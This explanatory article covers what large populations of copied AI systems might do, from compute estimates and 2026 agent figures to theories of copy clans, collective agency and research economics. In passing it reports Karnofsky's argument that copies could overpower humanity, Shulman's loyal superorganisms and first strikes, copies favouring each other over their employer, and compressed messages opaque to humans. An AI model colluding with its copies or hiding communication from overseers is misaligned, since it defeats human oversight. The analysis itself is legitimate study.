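# Unknown capabilities of AI systems that can be copied at scale, and why they are hard to anticipate

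## Human-level AI and what it means to copy it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a computer program, so anyone who has it can run many copies. Copying most software has few consequences, since a second calculator can do nothing that the first could not. It matters much more for a program that can do a person's intellectual work, because a developer with one such worker would also have thousands or millions, as many as its computers could run. No organisation has ever had such a workforce. The study of unknown capabilities at scale concerns what these copies could produce or coordinate that nobody has foreseen, and why tests of a single copy may miss it. This matters in practice because a regulator or developer normally has to name an ability before testing for it.

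Human-level AI means a system that can do roughly the intellectual work a person can do at a computer. The definition follows Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on the dangers of AI, which describes a system that has no human body but can do anything a person working remotely could do. This excludes physical work such as nursing and plumbing, but the standard is still demanding, because a remote worker can learn a new job, notice that an instruction makes no sense and keep a project going for months. A system that writes excellent code but can't do those things does not meet the definition.

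### Training once, running many times

The behaviour of a modern AI model depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers find these numbers by training the model. They run it on enormous quantities of text and tasks and gradually adjust the weights to improve the results. The computation this takes is called training compute, and the developer pays for it once per model. The trained weights are stored in a file, which a computer loads and uses to calculate the model's outputs. The computation needed for each use is called inference compute. Use does not degrade the weights, and a thousand computers can work from the same file at once.

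An instance, or copy, is one running session of a model. Instances of the same model start out alike and then differ in the material they are working with, so one may be checking a contract while another works on a physics problem. An agent is an instance that has a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code, and acts over many steps instead of answering once. An agent group, which the press often calls a "swarm", is several agents that exchange messages or divide work. A group capability is something an agent group can do that one instance cannot do in the same time, or cannot do at all.

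A hospital that wants a second surgeon cannot copy the first. Someone has to raise and educate another person for about thirty years, which costs as much as it did for the first surgeon. With an AI model, nearly all of the expense is in producing the first copy, and each further copy costs only the computation to run it. Karnofsky compares this to Windows, which Microsoft spent a great deal to develop and a customer can run for very little. The comparison is somewhat generous to AI, since a large model needs expensive specialised chips and Windows does not, but the first copy of a model still costs far more than each further one.

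The forum analysis *How large of an army could you make with the first ‘human-level’ AGIs?* points out that training consists largely of running the model repeatedly. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI at or near the human level.) The computers that trained a model can therefore run copies of it afterwards, so a developer that finishes training the first human-level system would already have the hardware for a large population of copies.

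### How many copies the training compute could run

Karnofsky turned this observation into a number. He took his inputs from the "biological anchors" report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which offers a way to estimate how much computation it would take to create a system of this kind and how much to run it. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. Karnofsky assumed 10³⁰ operations to train the first human-level system and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run one copy. Suppose that the developer then spends the training compute a second time, on running copies:

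10³⁰ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10¹⁶ seconds of work

10¹⁶ seconds ÷ (3 × 10⁷ seconds in a year) ≈ 3 × 10⁸ years of work

That is about 300 million copies for one year. Karnofsky's footnote gives the same 10¹⁶ seconds and 300 million years, which his main text describes as "several hundred million copies". He says this would be 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population and more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google. He treats it as only a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. How far that would go depends on what each extra copy adds, which is a matter for economic models. Karnofsky uses the number to argue that AI systems could overpower humanity if they tried, but the arithmetic does not depend on that argument.

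Karnofsky assumed both inputs rather than measuring them. He describes the framework as a bounding exercise and does not predict that the first human-level AI will come from one gigantic training run. He assumes that running the model takes about a tenth of the computation in the central estimate of Cotra's report. His training figure is about ten times the report's central estimate of the computation that will be available in 2036, the fairly early date he assumes. He also allows that a developer might run fewer copies of a larger model, or more copies of a smaller one, so the 300 million figure is better read as an amount of work than as a number of copies.

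The number of copies is inversely proportional to the running cost, which means that any error in the running cost passes straight through to the answer. With the training compute held at 10³⁰ operations, the division gives:

| Operations per second to run one copy | Origin of the figure | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Karnofsky's assumption | about 300 million |
| 10¹⁵ | central estimate in Cotra's report, according to Karnofsky | about 30 million |
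| 10¹⁷ | *How large of an army could you make with the first ‘human-level’ AGIs?* | about 300,000 |

If each copy takes 1,000 times more compute to run, the population shrinks from roughly that of the United States to that of a mid-sized city. The forum analysis also takes its figure of 10¹⁷ from Cotra's report, where it is the mean of her distribution. Two readers of the same report therefore reached compute estimates that differ by a factor of 1,000, which suggests that the evidence does little to constrain this number.

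The forum analysis also sets up the calculation differently. Karnofsky spends a fixed budget of computation over a year. *How large of an army could you make with the first ‘human-level’ AGIs?* instead keeps the training machines running at full pace and asks how much work they could do each day. The formula divides the training compute by the cost of one copy's year of work, and then by the length of the training run, for which the median guess is 60 days. With 10³⁰ operations this gives about 5,300 years of work per day, equal to some 1.9 million people working at once. That is six times the 300,000 in the table, because the machines could repeat a 60-day run six times in a year. (Anyone who checks the working will find a slip in the post: it gives the cost of a year's work as about 3 × 10⁹ operations, which comes from dividing by the number of seconds in a year instead of multiplying.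 The correct figure is about 3 × 10²⁴, and the formula in the post's footnote is right.)

The analysis projects much larger training runs by 2050, the year of its main result. The machines used for such a run could support around 1,000,000 copies, each working at 100 times human speed. Together, the copies would do as much work as 100 million people, or about 270,000 years of work per day. The analysis's estimate for all human research on AI capabilities is 547 years of work per day, assuming 200,000 researchers and engineers.

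The 80 per cent interval around this result spans three to six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and is wider for later years. At six orders of magnitude, an interval centred on a million copies would run from a thousand to a billion. Most of the width comes from uncertainty about the compute needed to run each copy, which has a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, compared with one for the training compute and half of one for the length of training. These figures reflect one person's degrees of belief, not the spread of any data, but it is hard to see how anyone could have justified a much narrower range.

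What a group of copies can do depends on their speed as well as their number. Some work can be divided among many workers, but some has to be done in order because each step builds on the last. In the forum analysis's example, a billion people with one second each could not solve a problem from the mathematical olympiad, whereas one person with a billion seconds (about 31 years) would find it easy. Research is often sequential in this way. The analysis estimates that Chinchilla, a language model of the time, produced text about 1,050 times as fast as a person types, and it settles on "at least 100x" for the first human-level system. A copy that thinks 100 times as fast uses 100 times as much computation per second, so the same machines could run either a million fast copies or 100 million at human speed.

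On these assumptions, labour would cost little. A copy running at 10¹⁷ operations per second on the chips available when the analysis appeared would use about $3.13 of electricity per hour of work, not counting the cost of the chips.

The forum analysis itself raises a serious objection to the whole framework. The cheapest way to make a system more capable may be to run it for longer on each problem, or to have many small models delegate to one another. The first human-level system might then be very expensive to run relative to what it cost to train, so a developer could have one to experiment with well before it could afford to deploy a large number. The more a system relies on extra computation at each use, the weaker the link between its training compute and the size of the population, and the less reliable Karnofsky's division is as a guide to the first year or two.

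### Agents at work in 2026

Companies now run enough agents to compare with these estimates. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published figures on its own use of AI in the post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) and *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) by the Reuters reporter Aditya Soni. Anthropic's monitoring systems checked more than a billion agent decisions that month. If all of them came from this platform, each running agent made a decision about every 80 seconds on average.

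Thirty thousand is one ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's 300 million, but it is already a tenth of the 300,000 that follows from the higher running cost. The comparison is rough because the count covers only one platform at one company, leaving out the agents that Anthropic's customers run, and because an agent does not correspond to any fixed amount of computation.

These agents are also not human-level in every respect. Anthropic rated its research and development on a scale by the nonprofit Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, at which AI works with no human in the loop. It found that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that Claude "can complete most of [a] task end-to-end" while a human supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work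 that Anthropic measured. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also examined internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic's invitation. According to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group Says* (2026), METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

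The need for human supervision limits how much large numbers of AI copies can accomplish in practice. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. The copies in Karnofsky's estimate, by contrast, could manage one another. An hour of an agent's work in 2026 is therefore not equivalent to an hour in his estimate, even when the agent does its task very well.

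The 2026 figures do support his point about how fast such a workforce can grow. The value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, according to the company's filing for its stock-market listing, described in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026). In April it passed the company's monthly spending on personnel, excluding pay in shares. Anthropic calculated this value at customer prices, so it reflects how much the company ran its models, not what the work was worth. The number of employees grew a little more than fivefold over a longer period, from the end of 2024 to September 2026, which is very rapid for a human workforce.

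### Three kinds of unknown

People who say that nobody knows what a large population of AI systems could do may mean different things. Treating these as one problem causes much confusion.

Sometimes an ability is familiar and only its arrival date is unknown. Fully autonomous AI research is an example. In Mint's account, a system at the AL5 level finds a problem, decides what work it requires, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use without human involvement. Trend lines give some help in predicting when such abilities will arrive. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) observes that a reader of test results in 2013 could have made a reasonable guess at speech-recognition scores for 2015. The same reader could not have anticipated that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. The idea of reading comprehension was familiar, but there was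 no trend yet to extend, and progress on one test reveals little about progress on another.

In other cases the ability has been measured, but its effect at scale is unknown. According to the filing, the average daily volume of code per engineer at Anthropic was more than 45 times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. ETV Bharat reports that METR's review found the company was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The two figures have different baselines and measure different things, so one can't be divided by the other, but the gap is far too large for the difference in dates to be the obvious explanation. More code evidently did not bring proportionally faster progress, and even a perfect test of how well a single instance writes code would not have let anyone predict the factor of two. Any estimate that multiplies the skill of one copy by the number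 of copies has the same problem.

The hardest case is an ability that nobody has thought to list. Karnofsky imagines his copies working as scientists, software engineers and quantitative traders, which are existing, highly paid human occupations. He discusses how the copies would coordinate only in a footnote, where he suggests that they could open email accounts and write to each other. Starting from human occupations makes the argument concrete, but it will tend to miss abilities that arise only when the workers are identical and number in the hundreds of thousands, because no group of people has ever been in that position. Testing is limited in a similar way, because someone has to think of an ability before writing a test for it. Tests that examine one instance at a time also cannot detect group capabilities, so a model could pass every such test without its developer learning anything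 about what 30,000 instances might do together.

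## Arguments from theory about groups of identical minds

Karnofsky's estimate starts from human jobs and multiplies them. A smaller body of theory starts from copying and is about what identical workers could do that an organisation of people cannot. Much of it predates today's language models. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) and Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) are about brain emulations, or "ems", which are hypothetical programs that each imitate a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's job. An em would have the person's memories and presumably the same wish to stay alive. Language models are made differently, so some of the arguments apply to them better than others. Shulman applied the central argument to intelligent software in general in a seminar talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations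 or artificial intelligence* (2010).

These arguments rest on assumptions and very little data. *What fully automated firms will look like* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2025), the most vivid of the essays, opens with Patel's admission that he is only 25 per cent sure of being roughly right. Whether a claim applies to the next few years depends on whether the models of 2026 fit its assumptions about the technology.

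### Copying a proven worker or team

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists easy duplication among the advantages of digital minds, since a copy starts with everything the original knew. Patel imagines Google with a million copies of its best engineers. Because the cost of training would be spread over so many workers, the company could afford to give them the equivalent of a doctorate in every relevant field.

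Copying also allows working methods that have no human equivalent. Shulman proposes saving an emulation's state at regular intervals, finding the state in which it worked best, and starting a copy from that state for each short task. The operator deletes the copy after the task, so every task gets a worker at its peak. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. In Hanson's scenario such short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs", do most of the work, at a saving of a factor of two or three. But a spur's experience is lost when the spur ends.

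Patel extends the idea to whole teams, such as the early staff of SpaceX, which an owner could set to work on a thousand projects at once. He borrows a question from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asks why excellent companies do not clone themselves until their descendants run every industry. Branwen answers that a company consists of people, so nobody can reproduce its culture and know-how exactly.

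Present models fully meet the technical part of this assumption. A developer can store an agent's weights, the text it is working from and its harness (the software that gives a model its tools), and restart from that point any number of times. Starting short tasks from a clean, well-prepared state is already common practice, because models often do worse as a session fills up with old material. It is less clear that copying preserves what made the original succeed. A team that built a payments company in 1999 had both talent and the market of 1999, and copying the team would reproduce only the talent. An owner who picks the best of a thousand teams by results will also tend to pick a lucky one. To check for luck, the developer can send the same team back to the same starting point a hundred times and count the successes, which no employer can do with human teams. Shulman describes a larger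 version of this process, in which thousands or millions of copies receive different training, the best performers become the template for the next generation, and the operator deletes the rest.

### Sharing and merging what copies learn

Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program that synchronise their databases periodically, so that each copy knows everything that any of them learned in the previous hour. Direct transfer of memories needs a standard format, however, so it would not work between just any two machine minds, and it would not work at all between the first brain emulations.

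Instances of a language model have such a format in a limited sense. They can all read the same text, and one instance can load the internal state that another has computed from a document, because their weights are identical. Both methods add material to a session without changing the weights, and a session can hold only a limited amount. If one of Anthropic's 30,000 agents finds a bug, the others can read a note about it, but no agent can fit everything that all 30,000 have found into its session.

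Patel's essay also makes the stronger claim that copies could be merged. It imagines a central system called "mega-Sundar", after Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, which sends specialised copies to every part of the company and then reabsorbs what they have learned. It might do this through written summaries, exchanges of internal representations or direct changes to its weights. Mega-Sundar would know about every customer conversation and every engineering decision, whereas a human chief executive sees filtered reports. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again", although he allows in a footnote that forcing messages into discrete symbols may be useful because it makes the sender compress information into an insight.

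Hanson had already raised a difficulty with this in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a blog post replying to Shulman's paper. Copies that have adapted to different jobs may have changed in ways that nobody can combine in one mind. The copy with the best average across all the jobs may be much worse at each job than the copy that specialized in it.

Current practice is closer to Hanson's picture than to Patel's. It is easy to combine the copies' results, but much harder to combine what they have learned. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes agents that start copies of themselves, give them subtasks and combine the results. To combine what the copies have learned, developers can train a model on the records of many sessions, but that is a separate and expensive process. They can also average the weights of several specialised versions of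 a model, which sometimes preserves the skills of each and sometimes damages them.

*AGIs as collectives* (2020), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, discusses a further problem with training the whole group together. When a group receives one score for its joint work, it is hard to tell which member was responsible for it. A member that starts to learn a new skill may get in the way of the others at first, which lowers the score and trains that member to stop trying. Ngo thinks this problem would be especially relevant to a group that began as copies of an agent trained alone.

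### Concentrating computation on one role

A human chief executive has no more hours in the day than anyone else. Patel argues that the owners of an automated firm could give a role as much computation as its decisions justify. He suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year running mega-Sundar, which would buy millions of hours of planning, simulations of different five-year strategies, and an analysis of every line of the company's code. Copies of the same system would also replace the company's 30,000 middle managers, so a single vision would shape every product and every reply to a customer.

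Patel's argument assumes that decisions keep improving as the system spends more computation on them. Current models do improve this way on problems whose answers can be checked, such as mathematical proofs or programs with tests. But a business strategy can't be checked this way until a company tries it in the market. If a system simulates a regulator's response to a merger a thousand times, any errors in its model of the regulator will appear in every run. Patel partly concedes that planning inside a firm needs an outside measure of success, which for a company is profit and loss, and he warns that a very large firm may drift away from it.

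Some problems cannot be divided among many minds, which is a reason to concentrate computation in one fast mind instead. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, suggests that a sufficiently fast individual can do anything a comparable group can. It adds that groups whose members have different knowledge and approaches may be an exception, but identical copies start out without those differences.

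### Trust between copies

People in large organisations often want different things from one another and from their employer. Bostrom argues that a "copy clan", a group of identical or almost identical programs with a common goal, would avoid the resulting coordination problems. Economists call a conflict of interest between an employer and an employee a principal-agent problem. Patel claims that an AI firm would have no such problem among its workers, but he expects a worse one between the workers, who would know everything about the company, and the shareholders, who would know almost nothing.

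Shulman gives the most detailed account of how such trust could come about. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. To make one, an operator runs copies of a saved emulation through psychological tests and staged situations, and inspects their software, until their loyalties are clear. Any further copy from the same saved state will begin with the same loyalties. Experience might change them, so each copy works only for a short time before a fresh one replaces it. Shulman thinks such copies could staff an army or a bureaucracy with uniform aims, and could also enforce a treaty between rivals. Joint teams of inspectors, copied from both sides, would send only short public messages and return regularly to their saved states, so neither side would need to fear that the inspectors would carry away its secrets.

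Copies might also cooperate because they reason alike. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. A player who faces an exact copy in an identical situation can expect the copy to make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual betrayal. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, since neither player's choice causes the other's. The argument also requires the two situations to match closely, which is rare when agents have different tasks and information.

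Developers already follow part of Shulman's method with language models. Many sessions start from the same weights and end when the task is finished, and new ones replace them. But no developer can reliably determine a model's loyalties by inspecting its weights, and identical weights do not guarantee identical goals. An em's goals come from the person whose brain it imitates, whereas an instance of a language model takes many of its goals from its instructions. If a buyer and a seller use the same model to negotiate a sale, the two instances will work against each other.

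Hanson doubts that even a real superorganism could keep its values uniform. He reads Shulman as treating values as a small file that every part of a large system could easily store. Hanson thinks values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind. Copies that adapt to different local conditions would then come to value different things, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. Shared values would also not be enough for coordination, since two people who both want a meeting to go well can still turn up in different rooms. Hanson expects property rights, contracts and trade to provide most of the gains with less effort.

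Hanson thinks ems would trust other copies of the same person more than people today trust their families or identical twins, and *The Age of Em* treats this partly as a danger. Copies of one person might favour one another at the expense of the firm or city they work for, so he expects strong policies against such nepotism. An employer benefits from the copies' trust in one another only if they also share the employer's aims.

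### When a group counts as one agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, offer a way to decide whether a group has goals of its own. They count a group as one agent when treating it as a single rational, goal-directed actor successfully predicts what it does. To make this exact they compare two models. The detailed model M contains all the members, and the simple model M* has one decision-maker in place of the group. A function τ translates detailed outcomes into simple ones, and a function ω does the same for changes to the system, such as a change in one member's preferences. The simple model is valid if, for every change y that ω covers,

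τ(outcome of M after change y) = outcome of M* after change ω(y)

where the equality is between probability distributions. In other words, working through all the members and then summarising gives the same forecast as summarising first and asking what a single agent would do.

The paper's first example is actor-critic, a common design in machine learning. One component, the critic, estimates how much reward each action will bring. The other, the actor, chooses the action that the critic rates highest. Neither component aims at the reward itself, but the paper proves that the pair behaves like one agent that maximises it. Examining each component separately would therefore not reveal that goal.

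In their second example, they simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that each vote on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. They compared the errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the original levels.

| Voting rule | Error, country as one agent | Error, baseline |
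|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (voters pay for the cost their votes impose on others) | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median (the middle preference wins) | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator (one citizen, drawn by lot, decides) | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating a country as an agent removed 95 and 89 per cent of the forecast error under the first two rules, but made the forecast slightly worse under the third. In this simulation, the voting rule determined whether a country behaved like an agent, so nobody could have learned this by studying the citizens alone. Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, members whose policies would stay the same whatever happened around them cannot form an agent in any interesting sense. They leave a general theory of when collective agency will emerge to later work. A developer could therefore use their definition to check whether 30,000 instances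 are acting as one agent, but could not yet use it to predict this from the design.

### Why nobody can list the results in advance

The argument for unlisted abilities begins with history. People found many ways of organising work by trial, and the results often went beyond what any participant understood. Evans and colleagues give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without knowing what the accounting system did for the whole economy. Writing, law and bureaucracy greatly increased what societies could do, although people's brains were no better than before, so a thorough study of one scribe would not have revealed what these systems made possible.

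Nobody has had the chance to learn by trial what a thousand copies of one person do well together, or how they fail, because no organisation of identical workers has ever existed. The closest human case is identical twins, who usually come in pairs and lead separate lives.

The number of possible arrangements also grows too fast for anyone to examine them all. Ten agents make 45 pairs, and if each pair either exchanges messages or does not, there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, possible networks. Since the agents are identical, many of these are the same network with the names swapped, which leaves about 12 million. For twenty agents the corresponding number is about 6 × 10³⁸. These counts exclude differences in who gives orders, what each agent knows and when it restarts from a saved state. Evans and colleagues note that social scientists have spent a century studying team size, hierarchy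 and the division of labour, and that researchers have applied almost none of this work to AI reasoning. Ngo adds that a group of AI systems could redesign its own structure, so new arrangements might appear that no person chose.

Counting the possible networks is the weakest part of the argument, because most of them would probably behave much like one another. Having too many cases to search completely does not make surprises common. Chemists cannot examine every possible molecule either, but they know a great deal about what molecules do.

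Specific mechanisms that would make no sense for people are better evidence. Hanson describes a "safe" that lets one em persuade another without revealing a secret. Each em puts a short-lived copy into a sealed space, where one copy can explain everything to the other. Only one bit comes out, which indicates whether the second em would agree if it knew what the first one knows. No human negotiator can do this, and a list of human occupations would not suggest it. Hanson did think of it in advance, however, so theory can anticipate at least some unprecedented arrangements, though nobody knows what share.

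*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that general ability may first appear in groups of weaker agents with complementary skills, a possibility that has received much less attention than a single powerful system. If so, a developer that waited until one model reached the human level before studying groups would start too late.

### Firms and armies as a guide

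One reply to these arguments is that groups of copies may be less mysterious than they seem, since firms, armies and governments already combine thousands of minds and scholars know a good deal about them. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson takes this approach. He assumes cheap emulations and applies standard economics, physics and social science to predict how they would live, arguing that past forecasters have foreseen the social effects of new technologies at least dimly. He also uses precedent to answer Shulman. Successful species and organisations often enforce loyalty and shared values on a small scale and much less on a large one, so Hanson expects copies to form somewhat larger units than people do, but none that span a civilisation.

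Even Patel, who stresses how different automated firms would be, relies on the economist Ronald Coase's theory that companies exist because organising work internally can cost less than buying it on the market. By that theory, firms should grow if copies cost less to coordinate. Patel adds that firms stayed small in the sixteenth century because it was too hard to manage thousands of office staff spread across many places. But the civil service of Ming China did roughly that, so there are more and earlier human precedents than he allows.

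The human record is most useful for identifying constraints that copying does not remove. Messages still take time, plans need feedback from outside, and someone has to fit the parts of a divided task together. Human precedent misleads when a familiar result depends on a trait that copies may lack. Shulman imagines a power that could destroy its rival in a first strike but would lose 90 per cent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Humans would regard that as a disaster, which is why deterrence works. A superorganism could replace its lost members with new copies and might treat the loss as routine. A general who had studied only human armies would probably dismiss the attack as irrational. No present system fits Shulman's description, but his example suggests testing each lesson from the human record by identifying the human trait behind it and asking whether copies have that trait.

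Many companies require two signatures on a large payment because the second person may notice an error or refuse to take part in a fraud. If copies of one model provide both signatures, the second adds much less protection.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose that a model answers 10 per cent of questions wrongly, every question has two possible answers, and different copies make mistakes independently. A majority vote of three copies is then wrong 2.8 per cent of the time, and a vote of eleven is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time. But if every copy makes the same mistake on 4 per cent of questions, voting cannot bring the error rate below 4 per cent, however many copies take part, and these unanimous wrong answers will look especially reliable. Experiments have to measure how often current models fail together, but their shared training is an obvious reason to expect it.

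One reply is that a single model can produce disagreement. Evans and colleagues report from earlier research that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, simulate debates between different perspectives as they work through a problem. Nobody trained the models to do this, and the researchers found that the debates help explain their greater accuracy on hard tasks. Such debates can expose errors in reasoning, but they are less likely to expose a false belief that all the perspectives share because they come from the same training.

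An operator can also give copies different information or combine different models. Hanson expects successful em teams to resemble one another in features such as age but to have varied information sources and thinking styles. He also warns that relying on brief copies of a single em could greatly reduce innovation. But variety weakens the other advantages, which depend on sameness. Two different models cannot simply load each other's internal states, and one model's reasoning is not a reliable guide to the other's. Sameness comes in degrees. A reader's comment on Ngo's essay lists nine, from identical programs with identical memories to systems with different designs, and an operator could mix them within one group.

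### The cost of communication

Thirty thousand agents form about 450 million pairs, far too many for every agent to keep track of all the others. Some agents would have to summarise for the rest, which brings back the filtered reports that Patel hoped to abolish. Faster thinking also makes message delays worse. For a copy that thinks 100 times as fast as a person, a tenth of a second's wait feels like ten seconds. Hanson estimates that ems running at 1,000 times human speed would have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality.

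Organisations also tend to respond more slowly than their members. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a shop assistant at the American chain Target who tries to stop a thief. The assistant can act at once, but the company may have needed months or years to develop the procedures that put someone there. Copies that read and wrote faster than people could make this process much shorter, but a group would still have to gather information and agree on a plan before all its members could act on it.

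Ngo answers that AI systems could exchange data much faster than human speech allows, and that a group's rules for communicating are easier to improve than a brain. He still thinks that a person with a brain twice the normal size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together, because the parts of one brain fit together more efficiently. He also suggests that slower, more limited communication between members might make the group easier for people to understand. A reader objected that the systems would respond by compressing their messages, and that well-compressed data looks like random noise to anyone who doesn't know how to decode it.

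## Economic models of what many copies could produce

Economists have a compact way to describe the costs of communication and duplicated work, because the same costs arise whenever a country or a company hires more scientists. If one worker produces one unit of research in a given time, N equally good workers on the same problem produce

output = N^λ

The exponent λ (lambda), which economists call the "stepping on toes" parameter, usually lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, workers never repeat each other's work or wait for each other, so ten workers produce ten times as much as one. At λ = 0, extra workers add nothing.

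| Copies | Output at λ = 0.5 | Output at λ = 0.7 | Output at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 631 | 10,000 |

A developer that runs 10,000 copies therefore gets about 100 times one copy's output if the exponent λ is 0.5, and about 631 times if it is 0.7. The average copy contributes about 1 or 6 per cent, respectively, of what it could produce alone. The exponent matters more as the population grows. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would produce the same output as about 17,000 copies that never got in each other's way if λ were 0.5, and about 860,000 if it were 0.7.

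These losses apply when copies work on a shared problem. If they were answering letters from 300 million different customers, λ would be close to 1, so no single value of λ can describe all the work the copies do.

### Measuring λ for groups of agents

In 2026, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimated λ for groups of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, his estimate was between 0.5 and 0.7, which he considers very much in line with economists' estimates for human teams.

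Ord treats a group of agents as another way to use inference compute, which he measures in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. He compares how many tokens a single agent and a group need to reach the same level of performance. In one comparison, quoted in *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), a group of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent, or half as many per agent. Because the four work at the same time, they could in theory finish in half the time. Four agents thus did the work of two, and solving 4^λ = 2 gives λ = 0.5. Across the range of Ord's estimate, ten times as many agents are equivalent to three to five times as many tokens from a single agent.

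λ mainly measures speed. It converts a group into the amount of single-agent work that would reach the same result, so it has no clear meaning for a problem that a single agent would never solve. Extrapolating from small groups to 10,000 agents is also risky, and tests of team size, covered in a later section, give some reason to expect the curve to flatten. But training agents to work together began only recently, and λ may rise as developers get better at it. Noam Brown, who leads much of OpenAI's public discussion of this work, does not expect parallel agents to make AI research a hundred times faster any time soon, but he has not ruled out a threefold gain.

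Some well-known forecasts assume much higher values. Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), points out that in an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, which means λ = 1. He also reports that a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling effective research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. If "effective labour" meant only the number of copies, λ would be about 1.4, and 10,000 copies would produce more than 300,000 times as much as one. The phrase may also cover the quality of the researchers, which would make the assumption less extreme, though still far higher than anything Ord found.

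### A ceiling on parallel work

Under the formula N^λ, progress can be as fast as anyone likes if N is large enough, as long as λ is above zero. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that this cannot be right. He gives the example of engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. However many join the project, they will not manage it in the next ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over, and some of these steps can't start until others have finished.

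Trammell therefore adds another quantity to the standard model, parallelisation technology, which is whatever people or machines use to divide research, coordinate it and combine the results. Examples include a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a production line at once and Anthropic's software for running teams of agents. Useful research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology. If λ is 0.7 but the available tools can keep only 1,000 copies usefully busy, a developer with 10,000 copies would get 126 times one copy's output instead of 631 times. Adding more copies would not help until the tools improved.

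This limit applies to AI research too, because no developer could have enough chips to run every possible experiment at once. Even if each weight in a model of 10 trillion weights were only a 0 or 1, the number of possible models would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion, far too many to store, let alone test. Experiments also take time. Some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs side by side but do not make each run shorter. A million automated researchers would also each need a plan that does not repeat another's.

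Copies of an AI system should be easier to coordinate than people, for the reasons given in the previous section. Trammell agrees and expects a large jump in the number of researchers who can work together when machines replace humans. But this jump happens only once, while the number of copies may keep growing. The effect on growth then depends on how quickly coordination tools improve. If they keep pace with effective research effort, the limit on how many researchers can work together never matters. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, AI research can still accelerate explosively, but later. If they improve just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely.

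Nobody knows which of these is closest to the truth. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for the same length of time. Researchers could then measure the group size at which agents start to duplicate one another's work, and how much that size changes with better coordination software. He also notes that automation could speed up research in ways unrelated to the number of copies, for example if each copy develops better judgement about which experiments are worth running.

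### Inputs that nobody can copy

Research and production need more than workers. A chemist needs a laboratory, and a factory designer eventually needs a factory. Copying an AI system adds to the supply of labour but not to the supply of laboratories, so a second economic model asks how much extra labour can achieve when something else stays fixed. A common version is

Y = [0.5K^ρ + 0.5L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

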